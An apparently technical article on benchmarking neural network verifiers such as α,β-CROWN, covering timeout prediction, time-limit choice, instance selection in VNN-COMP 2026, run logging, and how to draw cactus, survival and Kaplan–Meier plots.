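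### Stopping a run that will probably time out

Kaulen and colleagues tried to avoid much of this computing time by predicting timeouts while a verifier is still running. Their method pauses the run every ten seconds and estimates the probability that it will not finish within 600 seconds. If that probability is above 0.99, the method stops the run and records the instance as unknown.

The prediction uses information available before the first split, such as the initial bounds, the number of unstable neurons, and how close the attack came to finding a counterexample. It also uses measures of branch and bound's progress, such as the number of subproblems, the share already verified, the depth of the search, and the current bounds. For each ten-second checkpoint, the researchers trained a random forest on instances with known outcomes at 600 seconds. A random forest combines the predictions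 of many decision trees, in this case 200.

For α,β-CROWN, the number of subproblems and the current lower bound were among the most useful pieces of information. The number of unstable neurons helped little, possibly because 600 seconds was too short to explore the whole search tree. Predictions of the exact running time after ten seconds were too unreliable to be useful.

Kaulen and colleagues tested the method on eleven benchmarks with up to three verifiers, using runs they had already recorded. For each benchmark and tool, they trained on four fifths of the instances and tested on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had tested every instance. They report an average saving of 64% in running time. The total saving for α,β-CROWN was larger. It used about 71 GPU-hours instead of 326 and lost only 17 of its 5,785 solved instances.

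The time saved varied widely. On the Marabou benchmark, where timeouts took up nearly all the time, the method cut α,β-CROWN's running time from 51.73 hours to 2.47 and lost one solved instance. On a small convolutional network, it saved about a quarter of an hour and lost ten solved instances. α,β-CROWN had originally timed out only once on that network, which gave the model very little to learn from.

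These savings don't account for the time needed to collect training data. Each training instance has to run until it is solved or reaches the full 600 seconds. Running 400 of the 500 Marabou instances in full and using early stopping only for the last 100 would take about 42 hours instead of 52, a saving of 19%. The method is worthwhile when many more instances follow, as with 10,000 test images for one network. Training each model took less than a quarter of a second.

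Early stopping can distort a comparison because some tools lose more instances to it than others. The results on Oval21, a benchmark of 500 instances, show how this depends on the confidence required to stop a run. Oval and VeriNet are two other branch-and-bound verifiers.

| Confidence required | α,β-CROWN solved | Oval solved | VeriNet solved | GPU-hours, all three tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
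| No early stopping | 210 | 201 | 158 | 161 |
| 0.99 | 207 | 199 | 155 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 205 | 192 | 150 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 195 | 169 | 138 | 5 |

α,β-CROWN leads Oval by 9 instances without early stopping. Early stopping at a required confidence of 0.5 widens the lead to 26. The order of the tools stayed the same on every benchmark at all three confidence levels, but early stopping could change the order when results are closer. It may most disadvantage a tool that solves many instances late, since those runs resemble timeouts for most of their duration.

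A comparison of verifiers should therefore run every tool to the full limit, or treat a verifier with early stopping as a separate tool. Early stopping also rules out any later check at a longer limit. The models were trained to predict whether the verifier will answer within 600 seconds, so an instance that would take 700 seconds counts as one to abandon.

### A procedure for setting and checking the limit

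Suppose a team wants to compare tools A and B on 400 instances and has one machine for a week (168 hours). The team's users would wait about ten minutes for an answer, but some would accept 40. The team begins with a pilot, running each tool for up to 40 minutes on each of 20 similar instances that are not among the 400.

Of the 40 pilot runs, 28 finish within 600 seconds and take 60 seconds on average. Two more finish after 900 and 1,800 seconds, and the remaining ten time out. The whole pilot takes about eight hours. From these results, the team can estimate how long the 800 main runs would take at each possible limit.

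| Limit | Pilot runs that time out | Average time per run | Expected time for 800 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 s | 12 of 40 | 222 s | 49 h |
| 1,200 s | 11 of 40 | 395 s | 88 h |
| 2,400 s | 10 of 40 | 710 s | 158 h |

A limit of 2,400 seconds would take up almost the whole week. The team chooses 600 seconds, which is about as long as most users would wait and leaves time for checks. It looks only at the combined running times of both tools when choosing, because otherwise it could pick the limit at which its favourite does best. It also records the limit, the hardware and which steps are timed before the main runs start.

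In the main runs, A solves 295 instances and B solves 280. The team recorded when each run finished, so it can check the ranking at half the limit without rerunning anything. At 300 seconds, A had solved 288 and B 262. A's lead shrinks from 26 instances at 300 seconds to 15 at the full limit, which suggests that B might catch up under a longer limit. If either tool adapts its methods to the limit, the team should also rerun some instances with a real limit of 300 seconds.

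Checking a longer limit takes new runs, but a sample of the timeouts is enough. Verifier A has 105 timeouts and verifier B has 120. The team draws 30 at random from each and reruns them with a limit of 2,400 seconds, which takes at most 40 hours. The new limit is four times the old one because doubling the limit might add too few answers to show up in a sample of this size. A solves 2 of its 30 and B solves 6, which suggests that the longer limit would add about 7 answers for A in total and 24 for B.

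The estimated counts at 2,400 seconds are therefore 302 for A and 304 for B, and the difference has a standard error of about 9 instances. The team can report that A leads at ten minutes and that the two are too close to rank at 40 minutes. A is the better choice for users who would wait ten minutes, and those who would wait 40 can choose based on other factors, such as memory use or licence cost.

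## Choosing instances that do not decide the result in advance

Two teams can use the same tools, machine and time limit and still rank the tools differently because they chose different instances. Most experimenters don't run every instance they could. They drop the easy ones, balance the set by difficulty, or generate new instances, and each of these choices can determine part of a tool's curve before anyone runs the comparison.

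### Dropping what quick bounds can prove

Three benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT, leave out instances that a method called CROWN can prove. CROWN encloses each unstable neuron between straight lines, much like the sharper method in the toy example with two neurons, and never splits. α,β-CROWN builds on it, and SuperSimple uses it as the first of its two bounding methods. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet contain classifiers for small photographs, and ViT contains vision transformers, a more complicated type of image classifier. Each benchmark has 200 instances with a limit of 100 seconds.

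The α,β-CROWN team proposed all three. The team said it filtered CIFAR-100 to make the benchmark more challenging, and Ladner and colleagues reproduce this explanation. The networks' training used CROWN, so CROWN can probably prove many of the images, and an unfiltered set might barely separate the stronger tools. The competition's six-hour cap is another reason to filter, because an instance that every tool proves in a second counts as much toward the cap as a hard one.

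A filter of this kind removes instances that a fast incomplete tool solves early. Suppose that tool can prove every removed instance. Its solved count then falls by the full number removed, while a slow complete tool's count falls only by the number it would have solved within the time limit. The comparison therefore shifts towards the complete tool by the number of removed instances it had not yet solved. If the two counts cross once, the crossover moves to a shorter limit, or stays where it was if the complete tool had already solved every removed instance by then.

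In the earlier example with 100 instances, the incomplete tool solved 60 within 2 seconds and the complete tool caught up at 600 seconds. Suppose a filter removes 30 of those 60. The table shows two possibilities for the complete tool, one where the removed instances are as hard for it as the rest and one where they are the first 30 it solves.

| Time limit | Incomplete, all 100 | Complete, all 100 | Incomplete, 70 left | Complete, 70 left, removed ones equally hard | Complete, 70 left, removed ones solved first |
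|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 60 | 40 | 30 | 28 | 10 |
| 100 s | 60 | 44 | 30 | 31 | 14 |
| 600 s | 60 | 60 | 30 | 42 | 30 |
| 3,600 s | 60 | 76 | 30 | 53 | 46 |

If the removed instances are as hard for the complete tool as the rest, the crossover moves from 600 seconds to about 83, and at a limit of 100 seconds the complete tool wins by one instance instead of losing by 16. If the complete tool solves the removed instances first, the crossover stays at 600 seconds. The second case is probably more realistic for most complete verifiers, because they start with quick bounds. The first case fits a tool that begins with an exact method.

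The filter can change the scores even when the tools stay in the same order. VNN-COMP scores each tool on a benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points. In the second case, at a limit of 100 seconds, the complete tool would score 73 on the full set (44 instances to the best tool's 60) and 47 on the filtered set (14 to 30), although it trails by 16 instances on both.

The filter removes the instances that CROWN proves from α,β-CROWN's results too, so it doesn't obviously favour the team that proposed it. If another tool uses a different quick method, such as tracking sets of possible outputs through the network, any instances which that method proves and CROWN does not will remain in the comparison.

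For ViT, the team also removed images on which a strong attack, with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, found a counterexample. This removes another source of early answers but leaves few instances that could expose a false proof. A faulty tool that answered "proved" on all 200 instances would collect 2,000 points unless a competitor found a counterexample that the attack had missed. In CIFAR-100, about 18% of the instances the team kept, or roughly 36 of 200, had known counterexamples. The same faulty tool would gain about 1,640 points there and lose about 5,400.

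### Sampling by one tool's running times

Konstantin Kaulen chose the instances in Challenging Certified Training by how long α,β-CROWN took on them. He made 10,000 preliminary runs on each of six networks, all with the tool's standard configuration. From these, he drew ten instances per network from four categories.

| α,β-CROWN's result | Instances per network | Instances in total | Running total solved |
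|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in 0–10 s | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Solved in 10–100 s | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| Solved in 100–1,000 s | 3 | 18 | 42 |
| Timeout | 3 | 18 | 42 |

The last column gives three points on α,β-CROWN's curve. Rerunning the same configuration on the same machine would solve about 12 instances within 10 seconds, 24 within 100 and 42 within 1,000, because Kaulen chose those numbers. The curve's general shape is therefore not informative, though a shift caused by a different machine, version or configuration would be.

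The curve also doesn't show how common hard instances are. Timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark but only about 5% of the 60,000 runs it was drawn from. The proportion also varies by network. The three timeouts from one network represent 1,433 in the original runs, and the three from another represent 132. A new tool that solved half of α,β-CROWN's timeouts and every other instance would beat it by 15 percentage points on the benchmark, but by only about 2.5 points on the original 60,000 instances.

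It is less clear whether sampling by one tool's times helps or harms that tool. Suppose tools A and B each time out on 50 of 1,000 instances, and 25 of these are the same. A researcher uses A's results to build a benchmark of 60 instances in the proportions that Kaulen used, so that A solves 42 and times out on 18. B solves about 9 of those 18. How many of the other 42 it solves depends on which instances make up its remaining 25 timeouts.

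If those failures are scattered evenly over the 950 instances that A solved, B misses about one of the 42 and finishes with 50, eight more than A, an equally good tool. But B may well fail more often on instances that A solved slowly. If all 25 failures are among the 50 instances in A's slowest category, B misses about 9 of the 18 drawn from it and finishes with 42, level with A. Including many instances that A solved slowly can therefore offset the disadvantage to A of including its timeouts.

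The same sampling can exaggerate A's lead over a weaker tool. Suppose B instead fails on every instance that A fails on, and also on the 50 that A took longest to solve. A then leads 950 to 900 on the full set but 42 to 24 on the benchmark.

So the sampling tends to put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage against tools with different weaknesses, and to magnify its lead over tools that fail on the same instances and on others too. The mixture suits Kaulen's aim of measuring progress on difficult instances, but it gives much weaker evidence than a random sample for ranking α,β-CROWN against other tools.

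### Making a network harder without changing its function

Researchers can also rewrite existing instances that are too easy. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents ReluSplitter, the tool used to create the competition's Relusplitter benchmark. The tool replaces stable neurons with small groups of unstable ones that compute the same thing.

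Let z be the input of a ReLU that is positive over the whole permitted range, and choose a number τ between the smallest and largest values of z. In its simplest form, ReluSplitter replaces the neuron with

a = ReLU(z − τ), b = ReLU(τ − z), output = ReLU(a − b + τ).

For every input, a or b is zero, and a − b equals z − τ. The τ then cancels, so the output is still ReLU(z). But z − τ can be positive or negative, so both a and b are unstable.

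In Li and Nguyen's example, z = x₁ + x₂ + 1, with x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. So z lies between 3 and 7, and the neuron is stable. With τ = 4.5, the input of a ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and the input of b from −2.5 to 1.5, so both are unstable. The network goes from two unstable neurons to four, and the number of sign combinations rises from 4 to 16.

The rewriting also loosens the bounds. In the original network, a verifier can treat the neuron's output as exactly z. After the split, a method that encloses a and b separately between straight lines ignores the relationship between them. When z is 4.5, both are zero, but the lines allow each to be as large as about 0.94, so the method can only bound the output between about 3.56 and 5.44. Splitting on the sign of z − τ restores the exact value but creates more subproblems. A tool that detected the pattern could simplify it away,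 so the rewritten instances partly test whether a tool detects such relationships.

Li and Nguyen tested four verifiers on rewritten competition benchmarks. On MNIST_FC, a set of fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits, the average slowdown was more than fivefold. On two sets of larger image classifiers, some instances that had taken under 120 seconds were still unsolved after 1,200 seconds.

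The 2026 benchmark contains 120 instances, some with original networks and some with rewritten ones. The seeds come from ACAS Xu, MNIST_FC, Oval21 and Cifar Biasfield. The rewritten networks have triple the time limit, but this may not make up for the slowdown. If rewriting made every run exactly five times slower, a tool would have to solve the original within 60% of its time limit to solve the rewritten version in time. Slower tools would lose more instances, even though the rewriting affected every tool equally.

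Unlike ordinary hard instances, the pairs can also reveal wrong answers. Both versions have the same correct answer, so if a tool proves one and falsifies the other, one of its answers must be wrong. The difference in running time between the two versions measures how much the extra neurons slow a particular tool.

### Building instances that are known to be robust

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* presents VeriStress-GT, a framework that constructs networks so that a mathematical argument establishes their robustness in advance, without any verifier.

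One construction uses pairs of neurons that cannot both be zero. In a minimal version, x lies between −1 and 1, and the two neurons are ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(−x + 0.1). Their inputs add up to 0.2, so at least one output is 0.1 or more. The network is therefore robust if the correct class's score is the larger output and every other class scores 0. Bounding the two neurons separately gives each a lower bound of zero, which cannot rule out a margin of zero. The actual instances contain up to 128 such pairs, and the correct class's score is the smallest of the pairs' larger outputs.

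Other constructions keep the permitted change to the input below the exact distance at which the answer flips, or use layers that shrink any such change. The researchers ran five verifiers on 225 instances, with a time limit of 600 seconds for most instances and 360 seconds for those with polynomial networks. The table shows how many instances each of three verifiers solved.

| Construction | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
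|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired neurons | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 |
| Change below the exact distance | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 |
| Smallest margin at a corner of the input box | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Paired convolutional filters | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 |
| Attention, two constructions | 35 | 35 | 35 | 17 |
| Polynomial networks | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 |
| Layers that shrink changes | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Output constant over the input box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
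| Total | 225 | 193 | 188 | 160 |

α,β-CROWN leads NeuralSAT by five instances overall. Without the 14 paired-neuron instances, NeuralSAT would lead by 182 to 180. Without the 22 polynomial networks, the two would tie at 177. The number of instances of each type was the researchers' choice, so the totals cannot settle which tool is better. The rows are more useful, because they show what each tool finds hard.

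The 50 instances with shrinking layers do not affect the ranking at a 600-second limit, since all five tools solved every one. They could affect it a great deal at a shorter limit, because the average time was 2 seconds for nnenum, 4 for PyRAT, 61 for α,β-CROWN and 232 for NeuralSAT. These runs used a server with 32 processor cores and, apparently, no GPU, which probably slowed the tools designed to use a GPU.

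The clearest evidence about what causes timeouts comes from the polynomial networks, which raise each neuron's input to a power, called the degree, instead of applying a ReLU. The researchers picked a point where the network's answer changes, placed the original input 0.02 away from it, and set the permitted change to 0.02 minus a small buffer. In a separate experiment, they varied one setting at a time and ran α,β-CROWN on five instances per setting with a 300-second limit.

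| Setting varied | Values | Timeouts out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 2 to 16 | 0 at each value |
| Degree | 18, 20, 22 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Buffer | 0.005, 0.001, 0.0001 | 0, 1, 4 |
| Number of inputs | 50 to 300 | 0 at each value |
| Number of hidden neurons | 50 to 500 | 0 at each value |

Timeouts became more frequent with a higher degree and a smaller buffer, but not with a larger network. At every setting, the solved instances took less than 10 seconds on average. Each average covers at most five runs, so no solved instance can have taken as long as a minute, and a one-minute limit would have given the same counts as the five-minute limit.

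The experiment used only five instances per setting, all of even degree. The comparison of five verifiers also included four polynomial instances of odd degree, between 17 and 21. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT timed out on all four, but both solved the four instances of degree 18, 20 or 22 that had the same buffer. So whether the degree is odd or even may matter as much as its size.

The label "known to be robust" is also weaker for the polynomial networks than for the others, because it rests on a search that can miss a change of answer. The researchers searched from 50 starting points and kept the instances on which they found no change. Since all 225 instances are meant to be robust, a tool that always answered "proved" would get a perfect score, so a comparison that uses them also needs instances with known counterexamples.

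### What to report and what to keep

A published comparison should include the rule used to select the instances, the number available before selection, and the number removed at each step. If the rule depends on a verifier, the comparison should also include that verifier's version, configuration, hardware and time limit. If the sample was drawn by difficulty, readers also need the size of every category so they can weight the results to estimate how a tool would do on the full set. This estimate may be rough. For example, if 8,000 of 10,000 instances fall in the easiest category and the sample contains two of them, each of the two represents 4,000 instances.

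An unfiltered random sample avoids this problem. It need not take long to run, because easy instances finish quickly. With a timeout rate of 5% and a limit of 1,000 seconds, the expected timeouts among 100 random instances would take about an hour and 25 minutes. A hard set can then supplement the random one. If running times determine which instances count as hard, they should come from several tools or from one outside the comparison.

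The filtered and unfiltered sets should have separate plots. In the first case from the filtering example, the tools' curves cross at 600 seconds on the unfiltered set and at about 83 seconds on the filtered one. A plot that pooled 100 instances from each set would show a crossover at about 220 seconds, which is wrong for both sets and would change with the proportions in the pool.

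## Recording runs and drawing cactus and survival plots

After choosing the instances and the time limit, the experimenter runs every tool on every instance. A cactus plot uses only the times of the solved instances, but with a fuller log the experimenter can redraw the plot after someone finds a wrong answer and can tell which tools a longer limit could have helped.

### What to log for each run

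The log should have one line for each tool on each instance, with the outcome, the running time, the time limit, and whether the running time includes start-up. For a falsified instance, it should also include the counterexample so that anyone can check it. The hardware, memory limit and tool versions usually stay the same throughout, so they can go at the top.

Running time can be measured as wall-clock time, which is the time that passes between the start and end of a run, or as CPU time, which is the total time all processor cores spend on it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* limited each run to 900 seconds of CPU time and gave it four cores. A tool that kept all four busy would have reached the limit after 225 seconds of wall-clock time.

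Choosing between CPU time and wall-clock time can affect a ranking. In 2011, the yearly competition for SAT solvers, which are programs for the satisfiability problem, ranked its entrants both ways. *The International SAT Solver Competitions*, by Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues, reports that the CPU ranking favoured solvers that used resources efficiently, while the wall-clock ranking favoured those that used all available resources to answer quickly. CPU time leaves out work done on a GPU, so wall-clock time is the better default for neural network verifiers.

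Wall-clock times also depend on what else the machine is doing. Dolan and Moré (2002), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, ran all their solvers on one problem before moving to the next, so that changes in machine load would affect the solvers about equally. They repeated the runs on a problem if any solver's wall-clock time differed by more than 10% from the time the modelling software recorded.

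The outcome a tool reports can be misleading. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* lists 340 errors and no timeouts for the verifier CBMC, because CBMC returns an error code when it runs out of time. The elapsed time helps distinguish timeouts from other errors. An error after 900 seconds is probably a timeout, while one after two seconds is more likely a crash or an unsupported feature.

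### Start-up time

Ladner and colleagues measured start-up overhead in VNN-COMP 2026 by adding trivial networks to the runs and taking each tool's shortest time on any instance. The table shows some of the results, and when a nominal 20-second limit ends if the overhead is added to it.

| Tool | Overhead | End of a 20-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 0.9 s | 20.9 s |
| Vibecheck | 1.7 s | 21.7 s |
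| NeuralSAT | 3.2 s | 23.2 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 5.6 s | 25.6 s |
| PyRAT | 7.5 s | 27.5 s |
| ACT | 10.9 s | 30.9 s |

The shortest time on any instance probably understates the start-up time on a large network, which takes longer to load.

The organisers used the overheads only to adjust the limits, though elsewhere in the rules they describe subtracting the overhead from the running time. Both methods give the same solved count at the time limit T, since a run of t seconds with overhead o satisfies t − o ≤ T exactly when t ≤ T + o, but they give different plots. With raw times, ACT's curve cannot rise above zero before 10.9 seconds, while with corrected times it can rise almost immediately.

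Raw times suit a user who restarts the tool for each check, while corrected times suit one who could keep it loaded and run thousands of checks in a row. A paper can report either if it states the choice in the caption and treats every tool the same way.

### A cactus plot from eight instances

The following log is invented. Two tools ran on eight instances with a limit of 100 seconds each, and the times include start-up.

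| Instance | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 9 s |
| 2 | Proved, 1 s | Proved, 20 s |
| 3 | Unknown, 3 s | Proved, 60 s |
| 4 | Falsified, 1 s | Falsified, 8 s |
| 5 | Proved, 3 s | Timeout, 100 s |
| 6 | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 12 s |
| 7 | Unknown, 3 s | Proved, 90 s |
| 8 | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 35 s |

For each tool, the cactus plot uses only the times of solved runs, sorted from shortest to longest.

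| k | k-th shortest time, A | k-th shortest time, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 8 s |
| 2 | 1 s | 9 s |
| 3 | 2 s | 12 s |
| 4 | 2 s | 20 s |
| 5 | 3 s | 35 s |
| 6 | 3 s | 60 s |
| 7 | – | 90 s |

The plot then has k on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis, with each tool's points joined into a curve. A's curve runs along the bottom and ends at k = 6. B's starts higher, climbs more and more steeply, and ends at k = 7. A point at (k, t) means that the tool solves k instances with a time limit of t seconds per instance. A curve that extends farther right means the tool solved more instances, and a lower curve means it was faster.

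Brain, Davenport and Griggio (2017) warn in *Benchmarking Solvers, SAT-style* that the k-th points of two curves can come from different instances. At k = 6, A's time is 3 seconds and B's is 60, but B's 60 seconds come from instance 3, which A never solved. The gap between the curves is therefore not a speed ratio on any particular instance.

Brain and colleagues also describe a version that plots the running total of the sorted times. A's six points would lie at 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 seconds, and B's seven at 8, 17, 29, 49, 84, 144 and 234. B's sixth point means that its six quickest answers took 144 seconds in total, not that B needs a limit of 144 seconds to solve six instances. Crossovers in this version don't correspond to time limits per instance, so the axis label should say whether the times are cumulative. Readers can also recognise a cumulative plot if it shows times well beyond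 the limit.

### From SAT solving to verification

Organisers of the SAT competition were already drawing such curves in 2002 to check whether their time limit had affected the results. *Graphical analysis of SOTA cpu performances* (Le Berre, 2002), part of that year's competition report, describes the limit as arbitrary. After about 100 seconds, the order of the curves mostly stayed the same, with two exceptions. On industrial problems, a solver called 2clseq solved nothing more after 1,000 seconds, so zchaff overtook it. On handmade problems, the curves of zchaff and Berkmin crossed just after 2,000 seconds, possibly because of a bug in Berkmin.

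The cactus plot is named for the shape of its curves, which are low at first and then nearly vertical. The name was in use by 2009, when Audemard, Modeliar and Simon published *Pourquoi les solveurs SAT modernes se piquent-ils contre des cactus ?* ("Why do modern SAT solvers prick themselves on cacti?"). Their example plot shows seven solvers on 234 industrial problems, with times up to 10,000 seconds on the vertical axis. They knew of no satisfactory theoretical explanation for the steep part.

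Some researchers now prefer to swap the axes. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023), which reruns three decades of SAT solvers on the same hardware, puts time on the horizontal axis and calls its plots cumulative distribution functions "and not cactus plots". Others use "cactus plot" for both orientations. The online note *Cactus plot / Survival plot* uses the two names as alternatives but suggests that one plot may be the other with its axes swapped. Because the names are used inconsistently, it is safer to check the axis labels.

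### Swapping the axes and plotting what remains

With time on the horizontal axis, the curve is the solved count N(t). It is a staircase that rises by one whenever the tool solves an instance and stays level in between. A survival plot shows the share still unsolved,

S(t) = 1 − N(t)/n,

where n is the number of instances, here eight. The steps look like this.

| Time limit | N(t), A | N(t), B | Unsolved, A | Unsolved, B |
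|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 | 0 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 s | 6 | 0 | 25% | 100% |
| 8 s | 6 | 1 | 25% | 87.5% |
| 20 s | 6 | 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 35 s | 6 | 5 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 60 s | 6 | 6 | 25% | 25% |
| 90 s | 6 | 7 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 100 s | 6 | 7 | 25% | 12.5% |

B ties at 60 seconds and leads from 90 seconds on. The better tool has the higher curve in a plot of N(t) and the lower curve in a survival plot.

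A's curve should continue as a level line to 100 seconds, although its last run ended at 3 seconds. A could have kept running, and stopping the curve at 3 seconds hides that B later catches up. In the original layout, with time on the vertical axis, A's curve ends at its sixth point, so readers have to imagine the rest.

n must be the same for both tools and include timeouts, unknowns and errors. Dividing each tool's count by its own number of solved instances would bring both survival curves down to zero, as if the tools had solved everything. Instances that a tool did not attempt also belong in n if the plot compares tools on the whole set. In VNN-COMP 2026, for example, PyRAT took part in 24 benchmarks and Bright in 11. Bright's curve on the pooled instances levels off partly because it skipped some benchmarks, and the caption should mention this.

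### Linear and logarithmic time axes

On a linear axis from 0 to 100 seconds, all of A's steps fall in the first 3% of the width. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100 seconds, where equal distances represent equal factors, A's steps between 1 and 3 seconds take up 24% of the width. The stretch from 90 to 100 seconds, in which B leads, shrinks from 10% of the width to about 2%. A therefore looks better on the logarithmic plot to a reader who judges by how much of the width each curve is on top.

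Linear and logarithmic time axes emphasize different parts of the curve, so the better choice depends on which part matters. *The SAT Museum* uses linear axes up to 5,000 seconds. These make it easy to see that a solver from 2016, which changes its method after 2,500 seconds, then quickly solves many more of the problems from 2002. On a logarithmic axis starting at 1 second, everything after 2,500 seconds would fit into the last 8% of the width.

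Plotting time on both linear and logarithmic axes can also help identify why curves differ. Extra start-up time shifts a curve right by a fixed distance on a linear axis, while running at half speed shifts it right by a fixed distance on a logarithmic axis. If the number of solved instances grows with the logarithm of time, as in the model fitted to theorem provers, the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

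A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, which can be a problem after subtracting start-up overhead because a tool's fastest run then has a corrected time of exactly zero. One solution is to plot all times below, say, 0.1 seconds as 0.1 seconds and state this in the caption.

### Wrong answers

A wrong answer should count as unsolved in the plot, with the number of wrong answers printed next to the tool's name. Suppose tool A had answered "proved" on instance 4, where B found a valid counterexample. A's curve would then stop at five solved instances, and B's curve would reach the same count as A's at 35 seconds instead of 60.

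Including wrong answers in a plot can reverse a ranking. NeuroCodeBench 2.0, the benchmark in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, consists of 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. The verifier ESBMC answered 162 of them, all correctly. Pinaka, another verifier, gave 197 answers, but 82 were wrong. Pinaka would finish 35 ahead of ESBMC on a plot of all answers, but finishes 47 behind when only correct answers are plotted. Almost all the wrong answers from the eight verifiers came in the first few seconds, so including them would mostly raise the early part of a curve and make the tool look faster.

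No curve can show how much a wrong answer should matter. In VNN-COMP, the 150-point penalty for a wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones. Järvisalo and colleagues report that the SAT competition disqualified a solver that answered incorrectly. Someone who intends to rely on the proofs may also want to disqualify a verifier that answers incorrectly and leave its curve off the plot.

Rounding can make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. In VNN-COMP 2026, some counterexamples had inputs within the permitted range, but the network's output violated the property only if the organisers allowed an error of up to 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues gave these full points but did not use them to penalise tools that claimed a proof on the same instance. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers and both be counted as having solved the instance, so a careful experimenter would log such counterexamples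 as a separate outcome.

Separate plots for proved and falsified instances are often worth drawing, as SAT Competition's *SAT 2007 Competition Phase 2* (2007) did for unsatisfiable and satisfiable answers. In VNN-COMP 2026, for example, a single curve would hide that SuperSimple falsified 1,007 instances, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544, or 27% as many.

### Timeouts and early unknowns

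B's timeout on instance 5 is a censored observation. Statisticians have a standard method for such data, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study before it ends. At each time tᵢ when the tool solves something, let rᵢ be the number of instances still running just before and dᵢ the number it solves at that moment. The estimated share still unsolved after time t is the product of

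1 − dᵢ/rᵢ

over all solving times tᵢ up to t. Censored runs count as running until they stop, and then drop out.

For B, the product is 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/8, or 12.5% unsolved, which equals 1 − N(t)/n. The two always agree if no unsolved run stops before the common time limit.

Tool A returned unknown on two instances, both at 3 seconds. If these runs are treated as censored, the result depends on when the tool stopped. The table compares the real log with one in which both unknowns came at 0.5 seconds. When a solved instance and an unknown have the same time, the usual convention is to count the solved one first.

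| Time | Running, unknowns at 3 s | Solved | Estimated unsolved | Running, unknowns at 0.5 s | Solved | Estimated unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 | 2 | 75% | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 s | 6 | 2 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 3 s | 4 | 2 | 25% | 2 | 2 | 0% |

If A returns its unknowns at 3 seconds, the estimated share solved is 75%, which is correct. If it returns them at 0.5 seconds, the estimate is 100%, although A still solved only six of eight. A tool could raise its estimate by giving up sooner.

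The method goes wrong because it assumes that runs that drop out had the same prospects as those that continued. That assumption can be reasonable for a patient who moves to another city, but not for an instance that a verifier abandons because its methods don't work on it.

Early unknowns are common enough for this to matter. On NeuroCodeBench 2.0, almost a third of the inconclusive verdicts came in the first seconds of a 900-second limit, and the mix of early and late ones varied widely between tools.

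| Verifier | Correct | Timeout | Out of memory | Unknown | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | 162 | 539 | 211 | 0 | 0 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 292 | 265 | 0 | 318 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 390 | 152 | 361 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 4 | 0 | 894 | 0 |

2LS returned unknown on 894 of 912 instances, often because it stops when it detects unsupported mathematical functions. If all 894 had come before its first correct answer, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share solved would use only the other 18 instances and would be 14 out of 18, or 78%, while the real share is 14 out of 912, or 1.5%.

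The remedy is to count a run that returns "unknown" early as unsolved until the time limit, as the formula 1 − N(t)/n already does. Crashes and runs that exhaust the memory should be counted the same way.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate remains useful when runs stop early for reasons unrelated to the instance. If a power cut had ended B's run on instance 7 after 50 seconds, counting that run as unsolved would give 75% solved at 100 seconds, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate would give 81%. The full run gives 87.5%, so repeating the interrupted run would be better than either method.

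### Instances with different time limits

The cactus plots in VNN-COMP 2026 pool instances whose time limits range from 20 seconds to about an hour. An instance with a 100-second limit cannot add to a curve after 100 seconds, apart from the allowance for start-up. A pooled curve may therefore flatten at 100 seconds because many instances have that limit, even if the tool would have kept solving them at the same rate with more time.

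In this invented example, a tool solves 50% of any group of instances within 100 seconds, and 70% within 1,000 seconds if the time limit is that long. Sixty instances have a limit of 100 seconds, and 40 have a limit of 1,000 seconds.

| | Solved by 100 s | Solved by 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|
| 60 instances, limit 100 s | 30 | 30 |
| 40 instances, limit 1,000 s | 20 | 28 |
| Pooled | 50 | 58 |
| All 100, if every limit were 1,000 s | 50 | 70 |

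The pooled curve gains 8 instances between 100 and 1,000 seconds, although the tool could have gained 20. In VNN-COMP 2026, most main-track instances have short time limits, so the later part of a pooled curve describes only a minority of them.

The simplest solution is a separate plot for each time limit. The SAT competition of 2002 did this for its randomly generated problems, which had a shorter limit than the rest. If there are too many limits to plot separately, a pooled plot that ends at the shortest limit is still accurate, though it may leave out most of the tools' results.

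One can also divide each running time by the instance's limit, so that 50 seconds out of 100 and 500 out of 1,000 both appear at 0.5. The height of a tool's curve at 0.5 is then the number of instances it would have solved if every limit had been half as long, provided it does not adapt its methods to the limit. The plot is therefore a quick way to check whether the ranking of tools depends on how long the limits were. But it no longer shows how long the tools take, and start-up time distorts it. α,β-CROWN's 5.6-second start-up is 28% of a 20-second limit but less than 0.2% of a one-hour limit, so it is best to subtract start-up time before dividing.

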